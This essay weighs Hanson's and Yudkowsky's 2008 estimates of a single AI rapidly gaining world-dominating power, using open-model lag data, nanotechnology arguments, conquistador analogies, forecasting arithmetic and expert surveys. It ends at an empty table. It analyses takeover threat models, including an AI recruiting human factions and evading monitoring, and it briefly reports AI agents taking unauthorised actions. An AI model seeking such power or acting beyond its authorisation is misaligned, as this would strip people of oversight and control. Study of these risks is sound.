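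Other researchers got similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and estimated the gap at 4.4 months, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka tracked releases up to December 2026 on one fixed version of a test index, so that changes in the tests would not distort the comparison. He found most major open models two to six months behind at release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

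These estimates are probably all a little low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. People who can download a model may also lack the hardware to run it. The files for Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 specialised chips for running it.

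Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as a rival 4.4 months behind can. If everyone's progress ran twice as fast, roughly the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, the same lag would mean tasks 3 times as long. To be a thousand times ahead of that rival, the leader would have to double its capability about every thirteen days, or every five days if its lead were seven weeks. Nothing in the 2026 data comes close to this, so Hanson's low estimate looks reasonable as long as growth stays anywhere near its present pace, though we can't tell from the data whether it will.

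The lags may also get longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones between 2023 and early 2026, with the gap varying from four months to fourteen. In late 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months. The American government had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and developers were hiding more of the step-by-step reasoning their models write before answering, which is especially useful to copy. Hanson's list includes both legal barriers that keep inputs from competitors and the plugging of leaks, which makes copying harder. He had expected information to keep leaking, though companies can choose to reduce the leaks.

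### Secret models and new designs

All these comparisons use models that the public can test. Epoch points out that leading companies do not always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A company could keep its strongest model in-house and use it for research. Rivals could not then train on the model's answers, and public leaderboards would not show the company's lead. METR's work at Anthropic showed that unreleased models can noticeably change the measured pace of progress. It did not show that Anthropic was leaving OpenAI or Google behind, since they may have unreleased models too.

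At the current pace of progress, even a well-kept secret would give a company little advantage. Suppose its followers were already 4.4 months behind and it hid another four months of progress. If capability doubles every 5.5 months, the company would be about three times as capable as they are. It would also give up sales that help pay for its chips. Secrecy becomes dangerous when growth is already very fast, because most of the rise in capability might then happen in a few hidden weeks.

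Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, raised a more basic objection in 2025. He argued that a small group could still develop a new kind of AI, different from today's language models. If he is right, the convergence on transformers is evidence about the wrong technology. A new design would bring back the conditions Yudkowsky assumed in 2008. A few crucial choices might account for most of its quality, rivals could not use their shared standards to understand it, and the largest companies would have spent their money on a different approach.

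This is possible, and data on language models cannot refute it. But a small group could stay ahead only if it needed very little work to get from its first striking result to a system more capable than people. Yudkowsky expected roughly this, though nobody has such a design to examine. The current approach took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program built by three researchers at the University of Toronto, and other laboratories adopted their methods years before anyone had a system that could do much besides label pictures. If Byrnes's new kind of AI also needed years of development after its first striking result, large companies could copy it and would have far more chips to run it on.

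Paul Christiano, who expects AI progress to be gradual, thinks the growth of the industry has made the original scenario less plausible. AI projects now cost billions of dollars and the important results increasingly come from the biggest ones, so he finds it even less likely than he did in 2008 that nine people could take over the world with an AI. He thinks people are now mostly arguing about whether a ten-trillion-dollar company could grow explosively into a three-hundred-trillion-dollar one. That growth would take about five doublings, compared with Hanson's sixty. Such a company could still count as "single", but it would hardly have started out "nearly powerless".

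## Whether a lead in intelligence becomes overwhelming power

The 2008 claim requires an AI to turn its lead in intelligence into control over people and machines. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages that would enable a project to achieve "complete world domination".

Under the definition, a project that could dominate the world but chose not to would still have the advantage. Causing terrible damage is not enough, because an AI that killed most of humanity and destroyed itself in the process would not dominate anything. A person can therefore accept Hanson's estimate and still think AI very dangerous.

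Even a monopoly on the atomic bomb may not have met this standard. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 7*, led by KatjaGrace (2014), one reader suggested that the United States might have been able to dominate the world just after World War II by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that any small group within it would have found domination much harder.

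### From design to nanotechnology

Yudkowsky expected the AI to use its superior design skill to get molecular nanotechnology, which would let it act on the world without human help. The custom proteins were only his example of a first step.

Nanotechnology matters to the argument because thinking can speed up much faster than building. An AI can run on more chips within minutes if the chips already exist, but people take years to build factories and power stations. If tiny machines could copy themselves in days, the AI's physical power could grow almost as fast as its software. Without them, or something else that grows as quickly, the AI would have only the machines it could buy or seize and the people it could hire or persuade.

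Yudkowsky had good reasons to expect an AI to think fast. He noted that a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, far slower than a processor. He also guessed that scientists would be at least a thousand times faster if they spent all their effort on the key insights instead of chasing false leads or clinging to silly ideas. But he applied that figure only to "the cognitive part of the process".

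That restriction makes a large difference. Suppose people would need twenty years to develop a technology. If all the work is thinking, a thousandfold speed-up cuts the twenty years to about a week. If a tenth of the time is laboratory work that can't be sped up, the project still takes two years. Yudkowsky's example allowed three days for each delivery of proteins, so an AI could run two rounds of tests in a week or about 240 in two years. To rise in a week, it would therefore have to get nearly everything right from theory, whereas over two years it could rely on a lot of trial and error.

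One objection to the chemistry, quoted in *grey goo is unlikely*, is that putting an atom where a designer wants it requires other atoms to hold it in position and guide the reaction, and that a group of atoms able to do this would be "something very much like an enzyme". Most enzymes are proteins, so the objection does not rule out the first step of Yudkowsky's route. It casts more doubt on the later steps, in which proteins have to lead to machinery that builds hard, diamond-like structures that living cells do not make.

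titotal (2023), a physicist who runs simulations at this scale, examined the idea in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. The post reviews how far laboratory research had got, the obstacles it had met and how much machine learning might speed it up, because the chance of an AI inventing the technology quickly depends on all of these. In the comments on *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal pointed out that the investigation concerned one method of attack and was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole. Still, the 2008 scenario loses much of its speed if this method fails and the AI has no equally fast substitute.

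### How much the AI has to grow

Hanson gets sixty doublings because he measures power as total capacity to do things and requires the AI to match everyone else combined. An AI that starts with more capacity, as a large company's would, needs to grow much less.

One estimate in Grace's discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano replied that even then the team would have only a modest share of world output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a company that already has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion worth of machines, buildings and other physical capital, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion worth.

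| Starting point | What it has to reach | Growth needed | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below one person (Hanson) | The capacity of everyone else | Over 10^18 times | 60 |
| One person | The capacity of ten billion people | 10^10 times | 33 |
| A team with a billion dollars (KatjaGrace) | A modest share of world output | 10,000 times | 13 |
| A company with $1 trillion of capital (Forethought) | More capital than everyone else | 512 times | 9 |

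Nine doublings would take nine months if the company's capital doubled every month, but nine years if it doubled about once a year, the rate Forethought expected soon after AI reaches human level. Rivals would probably have comparable AI long before the nine years were up, and governments would have strong reasons to step in. The essay therefore treats a single company outgrowing the world as plausible but unlikely. A later note puts the chance somewhat higher, because AI might make physical capital grow faster if an explosion in software has already happened.

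RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that keeps widening because the leader reinvests what its AI earns. This requires the AI to be working in the real economy, so having a more capable AI in a laboratory is not enough.

Yudkowsky estimated that the AI's power would grow by a factor of between 100 and 1 million from the critical point to nanotechnology. He did not say how powerful it would be at the critical point. If it were worth one person by Hanson's measure, it would be worth between 100 and 1 million people when it got nanotechnology. To match the whole world, it would then need nanotechnology to increase its power by a further factor of between 10,000 and 100 million.

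Hanson and Yudkowsky were probably counting different things, however. Hanson's measure assumes that abilities add up, so that enough ordinary people can match any AI. Yudkowsky disputed this in "Hard Takeoff". A human has about four times the brain volume of a chimpanzee, but four chimpanzees can't do what one human can. Likewise, he thought a thousand scientists who had read a whole field between them would be less effective than one mind that had read everything and could connect it directly. An AI like that might need to invent only one decisive technology, and measuring its power as a number of people would underestimate it.

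Yudkowsky's measure leaves out much of what people could use to resist an AI. An AI that does the research of a million scientists does not automatically have an army, a power supply or a place to manufacture its inventions. Hanson's measure includes all of these, but it is too strict if the AI can win without matching all of them.

A reader in Grace's discussion suggested that an AI could steal what it needed or take control of the world's main armies. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that a firm growing dominant through AI was more likely to have its property confiscated than to get away with seizing other people's. But he took seriously one exception, in which an abrupt change in the value of different resources could take a company from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. That could happen if the ability to do AI research suddenly became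 worth more than almost anything else and nobody had seen it coming.

### Chimpanzees, Britain and the conquistadors

Human power over chimpanzees is the best evidence that a gap in intelligence can be decisive. People could exterminate chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees could not stop them. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of Bostrom's book, uses the comparison to argue that an AI would not have to be all-powerful to overwhelm humans, because human power also has many limits and none of them protects chimpanzees.

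Yudkowsky also took the small biological difference between the two species as a hint that a few final changes to a mind could make it vastly more capable. He called this only a light suggestion, because evolution had millions of years to add many changes and AI built by programmers might develop differently.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is much better evidence that greater intelligence can bring overwhelming power than that such power would come suddenly or to a single AI. Yudkowsky himself dated a great improvement in human tools to a few tens of thousands of years ago, and people needed all the time since to build their present power. They did it in large groups that passed on what they learned. One person without tools, alone among chimpanzees, could not rule them. An AI could skip much of this history by reading what people have written, but its opponents would have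 the same knowledge, along with the factories and weapons they had already built from it.

Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution grew over decades and then shrank. According to Forethought, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. A similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. (The calculation presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, since multiplying the 25% share itself would give 200%.) The historian Nicholas Crafts calculates in History Today's *The Industrial Revolution* that British productivity grew by only 0.4% a year until the 1830s. By the late nineteenth century other countries had begun to copy Britain's methods, and by the early twentieth the United States had overtaken Britain in income per person, according to *British Economic Growth and Development*.

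Britain also depended on the countries it was outgrowing. *Britain Was Too Small*, a post on Overcoming Bias, cites an economic model in which British incomes rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s, but would have risen by only 5% if a hostile power had cut off most of Britain's trade. The post concludes that Western Europe leapt ahead as a whole, and gained much more over outsiders than Britain gained over its neighbours. An AI or a company that needed other people's minerals, chips and customers would be in a similar position, and those people would have time to learn from it. They might not have time if it grew a hundred times as fast as Britain did, because, as a comment on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out, spying and copying would still go at a human pace.

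The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century were much faster. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque conquered key ports around the Indian Ocean. The Aztec capital had about a thousand times as many troops as Cortés landed with. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world without overwhelmingly better technology. He doubts that five hundred local warriors with the same weapons and training could have taken Mexico, because he thinks they would have lacked the invaders' skill and experience in choosing allies, planning far ahead and knowing when they could safely break a promise.

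Critics replied that the conquests in the Americas were mostly due to smallpox and other diseases. Kokotajlo answered that disease didn't help Albuquerque in Asia, and that even if it destroyed 90% of the American empires' strength, the invaders still faced enormous odds. The critics thought this underestimated the damage, because a society that loses nine people in ten also loses the chain of command it needs to fight. Others gave more weight to horses, ships, or the many local peoples who joined the Spanish against their rulers. Kokotajlo, who isn't a historian, later read three long histories of the subject and kept his conclusion.

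The local allies weaken the claim that a few hundred men defeated millions, but they don't make the comparison useless. Kokotajlo argued that an AI could recruit people too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions and ending up in charge of the winners.

He summarised the lesson as a force beating an opponent 10,000 times its size. If that ratio applied to the whole world, an AI would need the capacity of about a million people, which is twenty doublings from a single person instead of thirty-three. That capacity would also be within the range Yudkowsky expected before nanotechnology. Three conquests can't establish such a ratio, though, least of all for a world whose governments can warn each other within minutes. They do show that Hanson was too strict in requiring a conqueror to match everyone it defeats. But Cortés was not "nearly powerless" when he landed, and his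 conquest took about two years. His opponents also lost partly because they had never met a force like his. Once the Inca were used to horses, they did better in open battle, even with much smaller armies.

### A year to stop it

Hanson pointed out that people might notice a two-year rise in time to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered only that keeping a project secure for so long "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". He was right that people have kept secrets that long, but not always from rival governments. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the public for about three years, while Soviet spies worked inside it. An AI project hidden from the press but not from the major governments would still be open to attack.

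Hanson assumed that people who saw the AI would recognise the danger and agree to act. This is also uncertain, because after one year the AI might look like a profitable product, and its owner's government might want to protect it.

Yudkowsky had made a more general argument on 3 December. He wrote that "you can't count on warning, or time to react", because computers, like the fastest nuclear chain reactions, already work much faster than human thought. This is weaker than the claim in Hanson's sentence, which would be false if people got a warning. People who can't count on a warning may still get one.

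In 2026 there was plenty of warning about AI in general. Developers published tests of their models' dangerous abilities and sometimes paused work because of the results. AI agents also took unauthorised actions, some of which the developers discovered or disclosed only weeks or months later.

How much such a delay matters depends on the speed of the rise. If people took three months to notice, they would have twenty-one months left in a two-year rise, but a one-week rise would already be over. The 2026 evidence counts against a two-year rise that nobody notices, particularly at a large company whose staff and outside evaluators are looking for problems. It gives much less reason to expect warning of a one-week rise. A test measures only the model that exists at the time, so if the model changed greatly within days, the results would be out of date before anyone acted on them.

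In 2014 Christiano accepted that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but said he would be "quite surprised" if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. By 2026 the world was no longer completely unprepared. But the pauses were mostly decisions by companies about their own models, and stopping an AI whose owner wants to keep it running is far harder for the rest of the world.

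## How the two numbers were reached

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky published a calculation or put a probability on each of the events that would have to happen, so any arithmetic connecting their methods to their figures is a reconstruction. But they argued at length about how to forecast such an event, and much of the gap between their figures seems to come from that disagreement.

### Hanson's growth eras

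Hanson took the outside view, which means estimating from similar past cases. His cases were sudden increases in the rate of growth. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Growth was steady in between, and each faster kind of growth appeared "with little warning". So Hanson's doubts about the 2008 claim can't have come mainly from the words "without warning".

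He thought the world was perhaps overdue for another transition, and would be substantially overdue in a century. The dates alone give a similar answer. The era of animal brains lasted about 300 times as long as the era of human hunters, which lasted about 200 times as long as the farming era. If the industrial era were shorter than the farming era by a similar factor, it would have ended after thirty to fifty years.

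Hanson used this record to forecast an economy that doubles every week to a month. If the economy now doubles every fifteen years, as he assumes, doubling would become 180 to 780 times faster. *AI Risk, Again* (Hanson, 2023) uses the same method but gives a slower figure, a doubling every few months or faster. Four past cases are too few to make these estimates very precise.

The growth eras explain why Hanson expected fast change, but his low estimate depends more on his view that leaking information had spread the gains from farming and industry widely. In the 2023 post he allowed that humans, farming and industry had each probably started from a single innovation. But he argued that even with these, the three biggest innovations in history, large parts of the world grew together, instead of one tiny part suddenly exterminating the rest. This describes industry well but is less convincing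 for the first humans, who were few and whose descendants are the only human species left, though that took a very long time.

### From a broken trend to less than 1%

Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth eras didn't continue. Hanson put the chance of it stopping at about a quarter to a half, so it would be only "one or two bits of surprise". One bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads, and two bits is that of two heads in a row.

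This is consistent with a figure below 1%, because the 2008 claim requires much more than a break in the trend. The trend could break because no new transition comes, because it comes very late, or because growth speeds up less than before, and one AI would not outgrow the world in any of these cases. Even if growth were faster than Hanson forecast, thousands of firms might share it. If the claim can come true only when the trend breaks, an overall chance of 1% means a chance of 2% to 4% if it does break.

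Hanson can't have got those last few percent from the growth eras alone, because there are too few of them. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of an event from a few cases. It adds one to the number of times the event happened, then divides by the number of cases plus two. If none of Hanson's four transitions was a takeover by a single winner, the chance that the next one will be is 1/6, or 17%. Adding the origin of life as a fifth case, and as a takeover because no trace of any rival form remains, raises the chance to 29%. If human brains also count as a takeover, as Yudkowsky apparently thought, it is 43%. To reach 1% by this rule, Hanson would need 98 transitions without a takeover.

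However, he had a much larger set of cases in mind. He wrote in the 2023 post that ventures and innovations have consistently been small compared with the world economy, which is why its doubling time stays so steady. Every firm and invention that failed to outgrow everyone else then supports his estimate, and there are many thousands of them. Counting them all puts the chance for any one project far below 1%. The weak point is the assumption that a machine that improves itself belongs in the same class as steam engines and telephone companies.

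Hanson also mentioned bursts of anxiety about automation, which he says have come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, impressive new machines led many people to fear that all human work would soon disappear, and they were wrong. This history is a reason to distrust alarm that follows a demonstration of new technology. It is weaker evidence about self-improving AI, because the past false alarms would look the same even if the next alarm were correct.

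### Yudkowsky's weak inside view

Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems into three kinds. If every part of a system behaves predictably, people can calculate a result that nobody has seen before, as engineers did for the path of the first Moon rocket. If a case resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic about it, it is better to take the outside view and assume it will go as the others did. He put AI in the third kind, where something is new and the underlying causes have changed. For these problems he recommended what he called the weak inside view, in which the forecaster pictures the causes at work and draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only on questions where the support heavily favors one answer.

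His main example was Moore's law, here meaning the steady doubling of the computing power a dollar buys. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against extending the trend to 2015, but he objected when the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it past the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people. Human engineers had produced the trend, and their brains had run at the same speed throughout. If better-designed minds running a million times as fast replaced them, there would be no reason for the old pace to continue.

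Such minds would get through eighteen months of human thinking in 47 seconds. Yudkowsky claimed only that progress ought to speed up, and wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down. He did not conclude that computing power would then double every 47 seconds, since it might rise rapidly to the limits of physics and stop.

The argument about fast engineers is hard to dispute, but it supports a sudden rise in power much more than it supports a single AI gaining that power. Hanson also expected growth to speed up enormously, and he could accept the whole argument without believing that one project would employ all the engineers.

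Yudkowsky's theory also doesn't produce a percentage. When he and Hanson met at a conference in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking the theory against past growth rates. This surprised Yudkowsky, because it had never occurred to him that the theory should give numbers. "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.", his post of 9 December 2008, comes closest to explaining how he set his confidence. In it he asked himself what he thought he knew and why he thought he knew it, whether he was worried about having to write an excuse if he turned out to be wrong, and how indignant he would be if reality didn't match his analysis. The questions about worry and indignation measure how sure someone feels, so Hanson would score high on them for the opposite conclusion.

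### Tested and untested concepts

Hanson objected that few other people had adopted the concepts Yudkowsky had devised or tested them on a variety of events. Such concepts may fit the cases their inventor had in mind but fail on others. Hanson's own concepts came from growth economics and had been "vetted over decades by thousands of researchers". He thought they applied because the AI Yudkowsky described was a mostly self-contained system whose capacity depended on its knowledge and whose growth suddenly sped up.

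Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had assumed too much by using one word, "singularity", for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI. In his example, someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because its poison blocks the signals between nerves and muscles. The second prediction works even if nobody has ever drunk hemlock. Deciding which past events resemble an AI also requires some idea of what causes what, so Yudkowsky argued that Hanson's outside view depended on an inside view. He compared the size of the change from self-improving AI only with the dawn of life, which nobody could have forecast by extending earlier trends.

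Yudkowsky also pointed out that growth economists had tested their ideas only on humans. Hanson replied that economic models already leave out most of what makes people human. They often assume that everyone is selfish, lives forever and never makes a mistake, so to a first approximation an economist can't tell whether the agents in a model are people or AIs. Yudkowsky said the models still left out an AI's ability to enlarge and redesign its own brain. Hanson thought the models could treat this as a product that gets better, and said the question they were debating was how easily minds could be improved.

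He was right about that, so the economists' concepts don't support his figure by themselves. A growth model can produce a slow rise or an explosion, depending on the returns to improving a mind, which nobody had measured in 2008. Hanson's attempt to summarise Yudkowsky's case has the same gap. In his summary, the system with the faster growth rate eventually wins, so if the advantage is "large enough", one computer could go within days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Whether the claim deserves 1% or 70% depends on how likely the advantage is to be that large. Yudkowsky offered his own version in a comment, and said twice that if it made no sense, it was because he was rushed.

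### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky thought some forecasts sound bold only because people divide up the possibilities badly. He told of a man who was asked on the news about his chances in a new lottery and answered "Fifty-fifty", since he would either win or not. The man treated one combination of balls as being as likely as all the millions of others put together. "You won't win" follows from spreading the probability evenly over the combinations, though it sounds like a claim to special knowledge about him. Yudkowsky called such a statement an antiprediction.

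He also meant his argument about the narrow window between a week and a century (10^15 to 10^19 processor steps) as an antiprediction. An AI's rise would probably take less than a week or more than a century, and an AI that needed more than a century would lose to a faster one. He admitted that this version of the argument was naive.

The comparison with a lottery is weak, because a lottery machine makes every combination equally likely, but nothing makes every power of ten equally likely. A processor could run about 10^27 steps in the age of the universe. If each power of ten up to that limit is equally likely, the rise has a 56% chance of taking less than a week and only a 15% chance of taking between a week and a century. If each year is equally likely instead, the rise will almost certainly take more than a century. Chip factories, laboratory tests and human researchers work at a human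 pace, which is a good reason to give extra weight to the range between a week and a century, which Yudkowsky considered a narrow target.

### Seven steps

Hanson came closest to listing what the claim requires in *AI Risk, Again*. He wrote in running prose, so other ways of counting are possible, but at least seven things have to happen:

- a small AI venture finds a single, extremely potent innovation;
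- this lets its AI grow suddenly from tiny to more powerful than the rest of the world put together;
- other ventures can't use the innovation in the meantime;
- the AI becomes far smarter than anyone in nearly every important area;
- it manages the enormous coordination problems inside itself;
- it is a full agent with its own plans and goals, and not just a tool;
- testing and monitoring don't lead anyone to stop it.

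Hanson added that the AI's behaviour would have to end up almost completely at odds with its owners' goals. A catastrophe might require this, but the 2008 claim is only about how powerful the AI becomes.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all seven |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 13% |
| 95% | 70% |

Someone who gives each step a 50% chance therefore arrives at Hanson's figure, and someone who gives each step a 75% chance arrives at more than the 10% that Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky. These two people disagree only moderately about each step, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of about seventeen. Reaching Yudkowsky's own 70% requires every step to be nearly certain.

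Hanson seems to reason this way. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he put the scenario at "much less than one percent" because it combines too many assumptions that past experience suggests are unlikely. He may not have seen them as seven coin tosses, though, since one very unlikely assumption would be enough to put the chance that low.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates applies this to uncertainty about the steps themselves. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of the seven steps is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 99%. The average answer is still 0.8%. But there is one chance in 128 that all seven steps are at 99%, which would make the claim about 93% likely. In every other case, at least one step is at 1%, so the claim is less than 1% likely. Low answers are therefore much more common than the forecaster's doubts about any one step would suggest.

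### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a misleadingly low number. The multiplication is correct, but people are reluctant to give any step 98% or 99%. Someone who never goes above 80% can't give a ten-step claim more than 11%, and has to give a 21-step claim less than 1%, whatever the claim is about.

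The number of steps also depends on who lists them. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson lists eight conditions, including self-improvement, deception, careless monitoring by the owner and theft of other people's property. He didn't mean the list as a forecast. He wrote it for a proposed law that would multiply damages by a fixed factor for each condition that helped cause the harm. If someone did use it as a forecast and gave each condition a 50% chance, the result would be 0.4%, half the figure for seven steps.

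The steps also overlap. An AI that has already grown more powerful than the rest of the world put together must be good at most of the things that matter and able to coordinate its own parts, and nobody can have stopped it. If these three steps are each given 95%, assuming the growth has happened, and the other four are each given 50%, the total rises from 0.8% to 5.4%. With the other four at 75%, it is 27%. Hanson could reasonably reply that the growth step now includes most of the difficulty and so deserves far less than 50%. Combining the steps avoids counting the same doubt several times, but a forecaster still has to decide how large that doubt is.

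People can also underestimate a claim's probability by treating one route to it as the only one. Yudkowsky quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who said that lawyers avoid offering a jury several alternative motives for a murder, even though at least one of them is more likely to be right than all of them together. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff also had several separate supports, each of which could be stated briefly. These were computers taking over computer research, the large gap in power between humans and chimpanzees despite their similar brains, and the possibility that an AI suddenly gets a thousand times as much hardware. He could imagine a hard takeoff for any one of these reasons alone.

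If each of the three independently had a one-in-three chance of causing a takeoff, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − (2/3)^3, or about 70%. The match with Yudkowsky's figure is probably a coincidence, but the calculation shows how someone could be fairly confident of a takeoff while doubting each route to it.

However, the AI still has to stay ahead of its rivals and turn its intelligence into power, whichever route it takes. If there is a 50% chance that it does both, the 70% becomes 35%. The routes also aren't fully independent, since poor returns to better design would weaken both the argument from research and the one from chimpanzees. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that a list of alternatives can make an estimate too high, the opposite of the error that a list of required steps can cause. Slightly overrating each route can make an unlikely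 outcome look likely, since seven independent routes at 2% each give a total of 13%, but at 10% each they give 52%.

### How often technologies jump

A forecaster who trusts neither list can ask how often technologies have made sudden jumps. The research group AI Impacts collected cases to provide a baseline for AI, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises its findings. The group took 38 measures of progress, such as the height of the tallest structure or the power of explosives. For each one, it extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new record equalled. It called a jump large if it equalled more than a century of such progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible extension of it would reach the new record.

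Ten events produced large, robust jumps in at least one measure, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain ones. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as effective as TNT to twice as effective, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 made short messages vastly faster, but it transmitted so slowly that a ship could deliver a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

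On average, a measure had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or about 10% over a century. A jump is only part of the 2008 claim, and none of the ten events made one project more powerful than everyone else combined. If the claim requires a large, robust jump, its probability can reach 10% only if everything else it requires is almost certain, and it falls below 1% if everything else together has less than about a one in ten chance. On this evidence, Hanson's figure looks easier to defend.

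The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts (2015) therefore describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound. Most of the large jumps were in features of a product, such as the size of a ship. None of the six measures of how well a product did its main job showed a large jump. The two AI measures, the rating of chess programs and the errors AlexNet made in labelling images, had no jump of even ten years' progress.

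Some of the details are more favourable to Yudkowsky. The rate of progress changed sharply in fifteen of the measures, and in fourteen of these a jump came at the same time. A jump can also happen when steady progress crosses a threshold, and jumps of this kind can be predictable. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly that far. The first one to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners. Intercontinental missiles later caused a similar jump, and Grace thinks people could have predicted it by watching the speed of rockets.

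The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to past data. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper and steeper and reaches infinity at a fixed date. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Self-improvement with strongly rising returns would follow the same kind of curve, so an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful while staying exactly on its trend. Forecasters could learn very little about the chance of that from a count of past jumps.

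## Later estimates and how to compare them

In odds, 1% is 1 to 99 and 10% is 1 to 9, so the two figures from 2008 differ by a factor of eleven. Odds are useful because evidence multiplies them. If an observation is twice as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, it doubles the claim's odds and counts as one bit of evidence. A factor of eleven is therefore log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits.

That is the smallest gap that fits "less than 1%" and "over 10%". Yudkowsky's own estimate of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, which is 231 times the odds at 1%, a difference of almost 8 bits of evidence. Eight independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true, would raise an estimate of 1% to about 72%. Someone who started at one in a million, which is also "less than 1%", would need about twenty-one such observations to reach a similar estimate.

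### What the surveys asked

Since 2008 researchers have asked thousands of people about the future of AI, but mostly about events other than a single AI's sudden rise to overwhelming power. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports an early survey by Müller and Bostrom, who invited about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked people to assume that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to say how likely it was that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty.

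The hundred most-cited AI authors gave median estimates of 5% for two years and 50% for thirty, while people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 15% and 90%. Müller and Bostrom had organised some of those conferences, so many of the respondents who gave the higher estimates knew who was running the survey.

AI Impacts, the group that counted technological jumps, has run a similar survey four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the third, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. These surveys define human-level AI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom's did, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer to the two-year question was still 10%, the same as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. It was 10% in 2016, 2022 and 2023,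 although AI changed enormously over that period, which makes it doubtful that the respondents worked out the figure with much care.

AI Impacts also described an argument for an intelligence explosion, which starts from AI systems doing nearly all research and development, and asked respondents how likely it was to be broadly correct. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median respondent chose the 41–60% band in every survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a breakdown for 2016 that is less favourable to the argument. Half the respondents thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, which puts the median at the very bottom of the band, while 21% thought it about even and 29% thought it likely or quite likely.

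The newest edition of the survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median date for an even chance of human-level AI had moved from 2047 to 2042. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had risen from 5% to 10%. The survey analysed answers from 1,580 researchers, but probably included too few from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journal it drew on.

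The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and compare forecasts, has asked more about harm. It asks both AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The table includes two of its results, one from a project I describe below and one from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Condition | Answer |
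|---|---|---|---|
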